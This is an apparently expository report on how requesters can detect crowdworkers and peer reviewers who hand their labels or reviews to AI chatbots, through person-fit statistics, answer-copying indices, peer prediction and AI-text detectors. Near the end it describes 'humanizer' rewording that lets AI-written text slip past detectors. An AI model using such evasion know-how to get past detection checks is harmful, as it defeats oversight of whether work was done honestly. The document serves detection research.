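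Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found overfit in a survey of digital skills. They fitted the measurement model to responses from 6,245 Korean adults, who had rated how well they could do 14 tasks on a computer or phone. They then had an open-weight OpenAI model answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics. On 12 of the 14 items, infit for the AI answers was between 0.45 and 0.68. The AI model received one item at a time, so it wasn't keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones. The other two items, both about scanning for malware, underfit, with infits of 1.46 and 1.78.

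These figures describe items across all 1,300 invented people, so they don't show that one worker's record would stand out. Song and Hong say that low infit does not detect synthetic data. Counting how often respondents chose the lowest rating worked just as well. The adults chose it for 21% of the computer questions and 14% of the phone questions, while the AI chose it for at most 0.3% of either. A requester with human answers to the same survey could easily compare those shares, although a group of confident, skilled respondents might also avoid the lowest rating.

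Overfit is hard to detect from one person's lz. A very orderly answer pattern raises lz above zero, but lz can't rise far on a short test. In the five-item example, its maximum is +1.0. Many careful people also answer in an orderly way.

A high score is a different case, because lz measures how well a pattern fits the person's estimated ability. If a worker gets every item right, the estimated ability has no upper limit, G is zero and there are no errors to analyze. If they make one error, the only information is which item they missed, and careful people sometimes miss an easy one. In the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, the newer chatbots scored very high on both exams, possibly because some of the questions were in their training data. The earlier person-fit results came only from the older versions, so they probably overstate how well the method would work now.

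Copying only the hard answers from an AI may be easier to detect than copying all of them. Suppose a worker answers 20 items and, unaided, would have an 80% chance on each of 10 easy items and a 20% chance on each of 10 hard ones. The worker gets 8 of the easy items right alone and copies the hard answers from an AI that gets them all right. The worker's estimated ability rises to match a score of 18, which makes the two missed easy items unexpected and gives an lz of about −2.1. That is past the usual 5% cutoff but not the 1% cutoff. If all 20 answers had come from the AI and been right, there would be no unexpected errors for lz to flag.

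It may seem natural to look for extra clues in the choice of wrong answers. Drasgow and colleagues tried a version of lz that did this, and it was better at detecting simulated candidates with misleadingly low scores. It was worse for misleadingly high scores, which are what copying from a good AI produces. (Matching a worker's wrong answers to an AI's is a job for answer-similarity indices.)

A sudden improvement can be more informative than a high score. A worker who has been right 75% of the time has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 39 or more of the next 40 items right if their accuracy hasn't changed. Such a jump suggests that something has changed, but the cause could be practice, clearer instructions or an easier batch rather than AI use.

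### Scoring labels without an answer key

Everything so far depends on the requester knowing which answers are right. In annotation, that usually requires gold labels, which are answers the requester has settled in advance, often with help from experts. Gold labels are expensive, so a requester may have them for only a small fraction of the data.

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating workers' error rates without known correct answers. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may record different answers about the same patient. Their model gives each worker a table of error rates, showing how often the worker assigns each label to items of each true type. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each worker's error rates. It then re-estimates the true labels,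 giving more weight to workers who seem accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose two workers who are each right 70% of the time label a comment toxic, and a third who is right 95% of the time labels it harmless. If both labels are equally common, the chance of getting these three answers is .7 × .7 × .05 = .0245 when the comment is toxic and .3 × .3 × .95 = .0855 when it is harmless. The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore about 22%, so the one accurate worker outweighs the other two.

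The requester can use these estimated labels as an answer key for a person-fit statistic. When estimating the key for a worker, the requester should leave out that worker's own labels, or every worker will look more accurate than they are.

Delegation undermines this method because its model treats workers' errors as independent. If three of five workers copy the same chatbot on every item, they win every majority vote, so the calculation scores them as perfect and counts the other two workers' disagreements as errors. Repeating the steps does not fix this, so the requester needs some gold labels from people whose work it has supervised.

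### Few shared items and mixed jobs

Drasgow and colleagues observed that candidates who skip different questions are in effect taking different tests. Annotators nearly always answer different sets of items, which makes HT and G awkward to use. But lz adds up only the items a worker answered, so it can handle gaps as long as the requester knows how difficult each item is.

An item's difficulty is hard to estimate when only two or three people label it. Under the Rasch model, if half of people get an item right, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly 2/√n for n answers. That is about 1.2 with three answers, enough to scramble the order of the five items in the example, and 0.14 with 200. A practical design would have every worker label the same 30 or 40 gold items, spread over the batches and over a wide range of difficulty, and would calculate lz from those items alone.

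The shared items should also test the same skill. Albers and colleagues simulated a test with four sections of 100 items, in which abilities in different sections were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.4). When they treated it as one long test, the corrected lz wrongly flagged 9.6% of people at a cutoff meant to flag 5%. Someone who is good at spotting spam but poor at judging sarcasm could be wrongly flagged for the same reason. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* reports that using the wrong item model can also greatly inflate false flags at particular levels of ability, so the false positive rate for some workers, such as the weakest, may be much higher than the overall rate.

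### When honest people disagree

An odd pattern can have innocent causes even when the answer key is correct. Strugatski and Alexandron mention learning disabilities, and an annotator may also have misread one rule in the instructions. In subjective tasks, a "wrong" answer only means the worker disagreed with most of the others, so the key itself is questionable.

Suppose a worker labels 40 comments. Ten contain a word that most annotators find offensive, and an average annotator has a 90% chance of calling each of these toxic. The worker labels all ten harmless because their community uses the word affectionately. On each of the other 30, an average annotator has an 80% chance of matching the consensus, and the worker matches it 24 times, as expected. Under the Rasch model, lz is about −3.8, even after the ten disagreements lower the worker's estimated ability. That value would be strong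 evidence of misfit on a chemistry exam, but here the worker is giving a sincere opinion.

If a worker pastes every comment into a chatbot that tends to give the majority's answer, the worker's answers will fit the model well. A requester that removed the worst-fitting workers could then lose people with minority opinions and keep the AI's answers, which would be especially damaging if it had recruited those people to represent the public.

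Several workers who disagree with the consensus on the same items could belong to one community or could be copying from one chatbot. To tell these cases apart, the requester has to know what the chatbot would have answered.

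## Comparing answers with an AI's and with other workers'

A requester that has reference answers from an AI can easily count how often a worker matches them. Deciding how many matches are too many is harder, because an honest worker and a good AI will often both be right and so give the same answer.

### Why shared mistakes matter most

Suppose two candidates each get 90% right on a 40-question exam, where each question has one right option and three equally tempting wrong ones. If they work independently, both should be right on about 32 questions, so 33 shared right answers are not evidence of copying. But they should pick the same wrong option on only one question in 300, and only about 1 honest pair in 3,000 would share three or more wrong answers.

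*Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R* (Zopluoglu, 2019) describes an index that counts matching right answers and matching wrong answers separately. In an example with eight questions, five matching right answers are unremarkable because chance would produce at least that much similarity 53% of the time, but five matching wrong answers have a probability of only 0.4%. In another example, two candidates' answers matched on 43 of 56 questions, 40 right and three wrong, which was no more than their abilities predicted.

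### The K-index, omega and the generalized binomial test

The K-index uses only wrong answers. The Educational Testing Service, a US exam organization, used it to judge whether two candidates shared too many of them, as Holland (1996) describes in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*. *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics*, a testing company's guide, explains that the analyst counts the suspected source's wrong answers, then takes everyone who made as many mistakes as the suspected copier and finds the average number of wrong answers they share with the source.

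If the source has 12 wrong answers and these people share an average of three, the chance of sharing any given wrong answer is 3/12, or 25%. The K-index is the binomial probability of sharing at least as many as the suspected copier did. For a suspected copier who shares nine, it is about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,550.

The K-index rarely flags honest people. In simulations reported in *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying* (Sotaridona and Meijer, 2002), its false positive rate stayed below the intended level, but it caught fewer copiers than omega, the next statistic, when the exam had 100 or 500 candidates.

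The K-index is a poor choice for catching people who copy from a good AI, because it relies on matching wrong answers. If a chatbot gets 38 of 40 items right, a worker who copies everything can share at most two mistakes with it. Lewis and Thayer (1998) point out in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* that the index can't detect copying from a source with no wrong answers, and they found that its power was low even when the source had many. To address this insensitivity, Meijer and Sotaridona (2001) proposed an index that also uses matching right answers in *Two new statistics to detect answer copying*.

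James Wollack introduced omega (ω) in 1997. It counts all matches, right or wrong, and compares the total with what the suspected copier would probably have produced alone. It relies on a version of item response theory called the nominal response model, which gives the probability of choosing each option and not just the right one:

P(option v) = e^(c_v + s_v θ) / Σ e^(c_h + s_h θ)

θ is the person's ability, c_v reflects how popular option v is, and s_v describes how its appeal changes with ability. The sum runs over all the options. The analyst treats the source's answers as fixed and uses the model to find π, the suspected copier's chance of choosing the source's answer on each item. If M is the number of matches, then:

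ω = (M − Σπ) / √(Σπ(1 − π))

For an honest person, ω roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The generalized binomial test uses the exact distribution of the number of matches instead of a normal approximation (van der Linden and Sotaridona, 2006, *Detecting Answer Copying When the Regular Response Process Follows a Known Response Model*). A computer can build this distribution one item at a time. After each new item, the probability of m matches is π times the previous probability of m − 1, plus (1 − π) times the previous probability of m, where π is the probability of a match on the new item.

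In its usual form, the binomial test treats both people's answers as random. Suppose one person would choose options A to D with probabilities .6, .2, .1 and .1, and the other with .7, .1, .1 and .1. Their chance of matching is .42 + .02 + .01 + .01, or .46. Omega instead takes the suspected source's answer as given. If the second person is the source and chose B, the first person's chance of matching is .2. To use omega, an investigator must therefore specify who is suspected of copying from whom, which the binomial test doesn't require.

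Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, tested versions of these statistics on 12 national exams for Colombian schoolchildren. For each exam they paired students from different rooms, who couldn't have copied from each other, and made 100,000 such pairs. They set a cutoff meant to flag 1 honest pair in 1,000:

| Version | Honest pairs flagged per 1,000, across the 12 exams |
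|---|---|
| Source's answers fixed, normal approximation (omega) | 0.5–1.1 |
| Source's answers fixed, exact distribution | 1.3–1.6 |
| Both people's answers random, exact distribution | 0.4–1.2 |

The exact distribution did not guarantee an accurate false positive rate, because the calculation still depended on estimated probabilities. To measure sensitivity, the researchers replaced some of one student's answers with the other student's. Among the statistics that kept to the intended false positive rate, omega with the normal approximation detected the most copying at every level.

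They also proved that, if the match probabilities are known, flagging people with many matches is the most powerful test among those that use only the total number of matches. A test that also considers which items matched could do better, because a shared answer that few people give is stronger evidence than one nearly everyone gives.

### Treating the AI as the source

Omega is better suited than the K-index to detecting delegation. To use it, the requester replaces the source's answers with the reference answers and estimates how likely the worker was to choose each one unaided.

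Suppose a worker labels 40 items and would have a 55% chance of matching the AI on each without using it. The expected number of matches is 22, and the standard deviation is √(40 × .55 × .45), or about 3.15. If the worker matches the AI 33 times, z is (33 − 22)/3.15, or about 3.5. About 1 honest worker in 4,000 would match at least that often.

This looks decisive if the requester already had a reason to check that one worker. But if the requester checks 500 workers, there is about a 12% chance that at least one honest worker will reach 33 matches. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable family-wise error rate by the number of tests. For a rate of 5%, each honest worker's risk of being flagged can be no more than 0.05/500, or 0.0001, which requires a z of about 3.7. This raises the threshold to 34 matches, so the worker with 33 is no longer flagged.

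Comparing workers with each other would demand much stronger evidence. Five hundred workers form 124,750 pairs, and the same correction would require a z of about 4.9. (Wollack and colleagues (2001), in *Defining error rates and power for detecting answer copying*, describe a family-wise approach that keeps each candidate's risk of a false flag constant.)

The cutoff of 34 matches also misses many copiers. Suppose a worker copies all 40 answers from the same model used for the comparison, but two runs of that model agree on only 85% of items. The worker then has about a 61% chance of reaching 34 matches. Someone who copies half the answers and works out the rest alone has only about a 2% chance.

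Copying is much easier to detect with more items. With 200 items and the same cutoff for z, the test would flag the worker who copies half of them about 70% of the time. Annotators often label hundreds of items, so a requester can wait for more data before testing anyone. The requester should decide in advance when to test, because testing again after every batch raises the chance of a false flag.

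### Why honest workers match and copiers don't

These calculations all depend on the 55%. With only two or three answers per item, a requester can't estimate a match probability for each item as an exam publisher does. The requester could instead use the rate at which trusted workers choose the AI's answer on similar items.

If that rate is too low for a particular worker, the test can flag someone honest. Suppose the worker with 33 matches is unusually careful and would match a good AI 65% of the time unaided. The expected number is then 26 and z drops to 2.3, which is unremarkable among 500 workers. Shared taste can also raise the match rate in preference comparison. If a worker and a chatbot both favor long, neatly organized replies, they will often choose the same one, and no measure of ability would predict this.

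The requester's model and prompt may also differ from the worker's. An AI asked only "which is better?" may choose differently from one given the full instructions. Testing against five models makes it more likely that one of them is close to the worker's, but it requires five tests per worker. With 500 workers, the Bonferroni cutoff for z rises to about 4.1, so a worker would be flagged at 35 matches instead of 34. This small increase is worth accepting if the worker used one of the five models.

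Even with the same model and prompt that a worker used, the output may differ between runs. The requester can run the prompt several times to see which answers are stable and to estimate how often a worker who copied the AI's answers would match.

It may be more efficient to look for items on which the AI reliably gives an unpopular answer, since matches on these resemble shared mistakes on an exam. If only 10% of trusted workers choose the AI's answer on each of ten such items, an honest worker would match it on six or more only about once in 6,800 times. Six matches out of ten would therefore be stronger evidence than 33 out of 40. This calculation assumes that the worker's answers are independent, but a person with a consistent minority view could honestly match the AI on all ten.

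Workers who copy from the same model will also give similar answers to each other, just as they would if they had shared answers. Colombian exam officials look for this kind of pattern in whole rooms. According to Romero and colleagues, if more than 60% of the students in a room look suspicious, everyone there has to retake the exam under closer supervision. Accounts with similar answers could belong to workers who are colluding, to workers who use the same chatbot, or to one person. Reference answers from the AI can help tell these cases apart, because workers who share answers the AI doesn't give probably got them somewhere else.

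### Rewarding agreement that the AI can't explain

A requester can check whether a worker agrees with other people in ways the AI's answers don't explain, instead of checking whether the worker agrees with the AI too often. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues developed a method for doing this from peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict other people's and needs no answer key.

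They started with an existing method called correlated agreement. It gives a worker credit for matching a peer's answer on the same item and subtracts credit when the worker's answer on one item matches the peer's answer on a different item. The subtraction stops workers from scoring well by always giving the most common label. If 95% of comments are harmless, someone who calls everything harmless will match an honest peer about 95% of the time, whether the two answers are about the same comment or different ones, so the credit and the subtraction cancel out.

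A chatbot defeats this version because its answers do depend on the item, so two people who copy it will agree more often on the same item than across items. Conditioned correlated agreement removes that advantage by comparing only items to which the AI gave the same label. For a task with two labels, the steps are:

1. Run an AI on the items and sort them into groups by its label.
2. For each of a worker's items, pick a random peer who also labeled it, and add 1 if they agree.
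3. Pick a random item from the same group that the peer labeled. Subtract 1 if the peer's label on it matches the worker's label on the first item.
4. Average the results within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to how often the AI gave each label.

Suppose the AI calls ten comments toxic. A peer calls six of them toxic and four harmless. An honest worker also calls six toxic but disagrees with the peer on two comments, so they agree on 80% of the comments. If one answer were picked at random from each of them, the answers would match .6 × .6 + .4 × .4, or 52%, of the time. The honest worker's score on these ten comments is the difference, .80 − .52 = .28.

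A worker who copies the AI labels all ten comments toxic. This worker agrees with the peer 60% of the time, both on the same comment and across comments, and so scores zero. If the peer also copies the AI, both figures are 100% and the score is still zero, although the two workers would get a perfect result on an ordinary agreement check.

But suppose the worker's chatbot gives a different answer from the requester's on one comment and calls it harmless, as the peer did:

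| | Honest worker | Copies the same AI answers | Copies a run that differs on one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same comment | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Agreement across comments | 52% | 60% | 58% |
| Score | .28 | 0 | .12 |

The copier now gets credit for human-like judgment because the chatbot wavered on a comment that the peer also doubted.

When there are more than two labels, the method also has to learn which ones count as agreeing. It counts two labels as agreeing if, within a group, workers give that pair to the same item more often than chance would predict. On a five-point preference scale, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" might therefore count as agreement. Cheating by many workers can distort what the method learns.

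### What the method assumes about cheating

The mathematics assumes that items are interchangeable, that honest workers are equally reliable, and that an honest worker's judgment and an AI's answer are related only through the true answer. For opinions, the "true answer" has to mean something like what careful people would say.

To protect against every possible cheating strategy, the requester's AI labels would have to account for nearly everything that workers' AI answers reveal about the truth and about each other. Zhang and colleagues tested five models and found that the labels generally don't meet this condition. Answers from two runs of the same model remained related even after the researchers accounted for a third run.

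A weaker assumption is enough for what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a worker answers some items honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. The assumption is that, given the AI's label, two honest workers' answers share more information than two copiers' answers do, or than a copier's and an honest worker's do. This generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers, but it failed on preference comparisons when all the AI answers came from GPT-4. There, the measure of shared information was 0.256 for two GPT-4 runs and 0.225 for two human labels. This matters little when few workers copy, because a copier's randomly chosen peer is usually honest. If most workers used GPT-4, the copiers could outscore the honest workers.

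The guarantee also doesn't cover workers who form their own judgment and then combine it with the AI's. For example, a worker might answer "yes" if either they or the AI would say yes. The paper proves that two workers who do this can score higher than two honest ones. It calls such strategies complex and impractical, but someone who reads an item, consults a chatbot and sometimes changes their mind is doing much the same thing, and that seems a fairly ordinary way to use a chatbot. The method is therefore better suited to detecting workers who submit the AI's answers in place of their own than to detecting many of those who use AI to help them decide.

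### Results on toxicity and preference labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels. In the first, MTurk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five people judged each comment, and each worker handled 73 on average. The second contained 10,461 comparisons of two AI replies, each judged by two ordinary labelers and two experts recruited through Prolific. Each labeler handled about 180 comparisons.

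The researchers treated the original labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats gave an AI's label on every item, some guessed at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the workers. The five AI models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

They compared conditioned correlated agreement with four other scores. Simple agreement counts how often workers give the same answer, and correlated agreement makes the subtraction without using AI labels. The third counts only agreement on answers that differ from the AI's. The fourth is each worker's accuracy, estimated with the Dawid–Skene method.

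The table gives the average AUC when the workers who cheated with AI and the requester both used GPT-4. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement that differs from the AI | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
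| Hateful | .66 | .84 | .75 | .81 | .85 |
| Offensive | .80 | .92 | .92 | .89 | .94 |
| Toxic | .60 | .89 | .89 | .85 | .91 |
| Preference | .65 | .70 | .70 | .68 | .85 |

The new method has a small advantage on three of the tasks and a large one on preference comparisons, where it was also more consistent. Its worst tenth of trials there had an AUC of .77 or lower, compared with .45 or lower for the best of the other methods. An AUC below .5 means that cheats tend to score higher than the original workers.

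Across all five models and four tasks, the new method's average AUC ranged from .78 to .94, but it wasn't always the highest. When the cheats used Phi on preference comparisons, Dawid–Skene reached .97, compared with .93 for the new method. Dawid–Skene also does well when there are few AI cheats or each uses a different model, because their answers then stand out from everyone else's. Those answers may stand out less with newer models, if these agree more with people and with one another.

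These results are good enough for ranking workers but not for accusing them. If the scores of honest workers and cheats were normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about a fifth of the cheats at an AUC of .85 and about 45% at an AUC of .94. The cheats in these figures also include people who guess or repeat one label, so the figures don't measure how well the method detects AI use specifically. The theory covers workers who copy AI answers for only some items, but the simulated AI cheats copied them for every item.

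The requester may not need AI labels for every item. AI labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every test, and a fifth was sometimes enough. If the requester doesn't know which model workers use, the paper suggests calculating a score with each candidate model and keeping the lowest. This worked when cheats chose between two models and the requester had answers from both. It offers much less protection against a model the requester hasn't tried.

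### When an AI's labels look like a person's

Comparing answers works only if an AI's choices differ enough from an honest worker's. Two studies tested how much they differ by checking whether an AI could replace one of the human annotators.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured whether the group's agreement changed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. To decide which changes were negligible, they compared alpha between two groups of people doing the same task.

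| Task | People only | One person replaced by the AI | One person replaced by random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating movies | .199 | .199 | .164 |
| Judging political statements | .098 | .100 | .090 |

The AI passed the test for equivalence on movie ratings (p = 0.004) but not on the truthfulness of political statements (p = 0.155). Its average effect on agreement was tiny in both tasks, but the results for political statements were too variable to establish equivalence, so failing the test doesn't show that the AI was easy to recognize. However, the model avoided calling statements simply true or false, and a requester could look for that pattern.

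The test is also rather insensitive. With 43 people in each group judging political statements, replacing one of them can't change alpha much, and even random labels lowered it by only .008. The p-values depend partly on how many times the researchers resampled their data, so they deserve less weight than the alphas.

The later study is broader and gives more reason to doubt that anyone can recognize AI labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and sampled 100 texts from each. The three authors, all PhD students, labeled the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models followed the same instructions. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha was .61 between humans and .47 to .64 between models and humans, excluding one old, weak model. On the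 other seven tasks, alpha was .28 between humans and .29 to .44 between models and humans, again excluding that model.

Texts that were hard for people were also hard for the models. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one of the three people about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66% when those two disagreed. The models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided people. This makes the wavering copier in the earlier example quite realistic, since a chatbot may change its answer on the same comments that people find doubtful.

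Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers, disabled pasting and screened them for bots. These workers agreed with the three PhD students less than the language models did. A requester who treats answers similar to an AI's as suspicious could therefore flag the most careful workers. Clearer instructions may make this problem worse. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement between humans (alpha) rose from about .27 to .64, and several models reached .54 to .64.

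Copying from an AI may still be detectable. Detection depends on the gap between how often honest workers match the reference answers and how often copiers do. Even if an AI agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, its answers may match those from a second run more often still. Zhang and colleagues detected simulated copiers on preference comparisons even though GPT-4's labels were initially more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

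That gap may be narrow on simple labels. Suppose 70% of texts are so clear that everyone gives the AI's answer. On the rest, an honest worker matches it 60% of the time and a copier 80%. Only the unclear texts help distinguish them. With the cutoff for 500 workers, the requester would need about 83 unclear texts, or 280 texts in all, for an even chance of flagging someone who copied every answer. The requester could reduce the total by using a larger share of unclear texts, but a worker who labels 40 comments and leaves would still label too few.

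## Judging written answers and reviews by their text

A 300-word review gives a requester more to compare with an AI's output than a single label does, because it contains hundreds of word choices. The requester can try to decide whether an AI wrote a particular text, or estimate how much of a large collection came from AI without judging each text. Estimating the share is easier because the requester can measure the average error and subtract it, and because no worker will be dismissed based on the estimate.

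### Estimating the AI-written share of a collection

Some words became far more common in peer reviews after ChatGPT appeared. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, "commendable" was about 10 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, and "meticulous" about 35 times. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used such shifts to estimate how much of the text came from AI:

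1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, which people must have written.
2. Give a language model the conference's instructions and the papers, and have it write reviews too.
3. For each adjective, find the share of sentences that contain it in each set.
4. Find the mixture of the two sets that best explains the new reviews.

The last step chooses the value of α, the AI-written share, that maximizes this sum over all the new sentences x:

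Σ log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of the sentence's adjectives if a person wrote it, and Q(x) is the probability if an AI did. The method calculates each by multiplying together the frequency of every adjective the sentence contains and one minus the frequency of every adjective it lacks.

With one marker word, the calculation is simple. Suppose "commendable" occurs in 0.1% of human sentences, 3% of AI sentences and 0.4% of the new sentences. The estimated AI share of the new sentences is (0.4 − 0.1)/(3 − 0.1), or about 10%. This is the same correction formula used for a classifier, with the word acting as a very weak one.

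The word proves little about one reviewer. With the same numbers, humans would have written about 22% of the sentences containing it, and 97% of the AI sentences would not contain it. Estimates for the whole collection are also noisy when they rely on one word. Only about 40 of 10,000 sentences would include it, so chance could put the estimated share of AI sentences anywhere from 6% to 15%. Using all the non-technical adjectives makes the estimate much steadier.

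Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions. Among the methods they tried that classified each text separately, the best was off by as much as 11.2 points.

The estimates cover only the first year after ChatGPT's release. They put the share of review sentences that AI had written or substantially changed at 10.6% for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 6.5% for the robotics conference CoRL 2023 and 16.9% for the language-technology conference EMNLP 2023. For the first three, the method also found about 2% in the previous year's reviews, when the true figure should have been near zero. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant increase.

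Having ChatGPT correct typos and grammar hardly changed the estimate, so the method doesn't count light proofreading as AI writing. It does count reviews that an AI expanded from a person's outline. If a reviewer reads the paper, lists its faults and has ChatGPT turn the list into paragraphs, that review raises the estimate as much as one ChatGPT wrote for someone who never opened the paper.

The word frequencies also need regular updating, because people pick up words from the AI text they read. If human use of "commendable" had risen to 0.2% in the example, the true AI share would be about 7%, but a requester using the old frequency would still estimate 10%. With fresh samples of human and AI writing, a company could use this method to check whether a new rule had reduced AI use across a project, without accusing anyone.

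### Reviews at ICLR from 2024 to 2026

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the same ICLR 2024 reviews. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% probability of being human-written. After subtracting the average rate of false flags on reviews from 2018 to 2023, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews were AI-assisted. This is a minimum because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

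AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, than human reviews of the same paper. Among otherwise similar papers near the acceptance threshold, those with one AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Because the score comparison is between reviews of the same paper, better papers can't explain the higher scores, but lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

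The best-known figure for ICLR 2026 comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. The detector, EditLens, sorts each text into one of five categories, from fully human through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated.

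| Conference | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed | 10.6% | Liang and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews with AI assistance | At least 15.8% | Russo Latona and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews that AI wrote entirely | 21% | Emi |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews with any AI involvement | More than 50% | Emi |

The real growth was probably larger than the rise from 16% to 21%, because the 2024 figure includes reviews that were only partly AI-written.

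Reviews wrongly flagged as AI-written can't explain much of the 2026 figure. When Emi ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labeled none of them fully AI-generated and only about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited by AI. It is less certain that EditLens can tell heavy AI editing from full generation, because the 2022 reviews contain neither and so can't be used to test this.

ICLR let reviewers use AI to improve their wording, but an entirely AI-written review could violate its code of ethics. Emi argues that the scores show reviewers also left the judgment to AI, because polishing alone would leave scores unchanged. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the average score was about 4.1 in human reviews and 4.4 in fully AI-generated ones. The gap fits this argument, but it would also appear if the reviewers who used AI were already more lenient, and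 these averages don't compare reviews of the same paper.

### How classifiers judge a single text

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it, and treat very predictable text as AI-written. Others compare the predictions of two models. Still others, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on many examples of human and AI writing. All of them judge a text by its style, so they can misclassify a person's writing as AI-written if its style is unusually regular.

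Results depend heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was 0.0% for one detector, 25% for another and 100% for a third. (One author works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.) The researchers used each detector's default settings, so some of the worst results may reflect a cutoff that didn't suit academic prose. A requester who used the same detector with its default settings would have made the same errors.

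Professional editing by people also changed how often detectors flagged manuscripts as AI-written. One detector flagged 16.7% of the original manuscripts and 7.6% of the edited ones, while another's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Since no AI wrote either version, the detectors were responding to style.

The leading commercial detectors now mistake unaided human writing for AI text much less often. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used applications to a US master's program, each with at least five essays, from before ChatGPT could have had much effect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both detectors on 200 human texts from a public benchmark.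 *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran the largest test, in which Pangram flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

| Human writing | GPTZero | Pangram | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Applicants with any essay flagged | 0.8% | 0.3% | Isley and colleagues |
| Benchmark texts | 0% | 0% | *Synthetic Sources?* |
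| Web pages | Not tested | 0.01% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |

The zeros come from only a few hundred texts each, so they can't rule out a false positive rate of around 1%. The result for web pages is much stronger, but it may not apply to critiques of chatbot replies. The false positive rate also depends on the cutoff. Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts. When they included lower-confidence and "mixed" verdicts, false positives per essay rose about tenfold.

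The best-known worry about these tools, that they discriminate against non-native speakers, is based on an older generation of detectors. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found this bias in several popular ones. Turnitin, which sells detection to schools, later reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But errors were so rare in their data that they could have missed a modest gap, and Park and colleagues' results show that some free detectors remain unusable on non-native writing. Evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers is still anecdotal.

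Even when the average false positive rate is very low, a few people can face an unfair risk. As Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, a reviewer who naturally writes like an AI would be wrongly flagged again and again. Three flags against one worker are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if errors were independent.

### Edited, translated and short texts

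Detectors make more consequential errors when an AI rewrites something a person wrote. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the 2013–2015 abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, although people had done all the research and written the first version. The prompt asked for at least some rewriting, not just grammar corrections, so the flags were right about the wording, but they did not show that anyone had delegated their judgment to AI.

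Detectors can flag someone trying to hide AI use less often than an honest person who asks AI to polish their writing. Karr and colleagues also ran AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then each flagged fewer than 4% of them. Without that step, Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts Gemini wrote from the full article, and GPTZero flagged about 85%.

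In the same study, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues treat this as a warning that error rates may differ between fields. Differences in AI use seem at least as likely to explain the gap, since neither detector flagged any older abstracts in any field.

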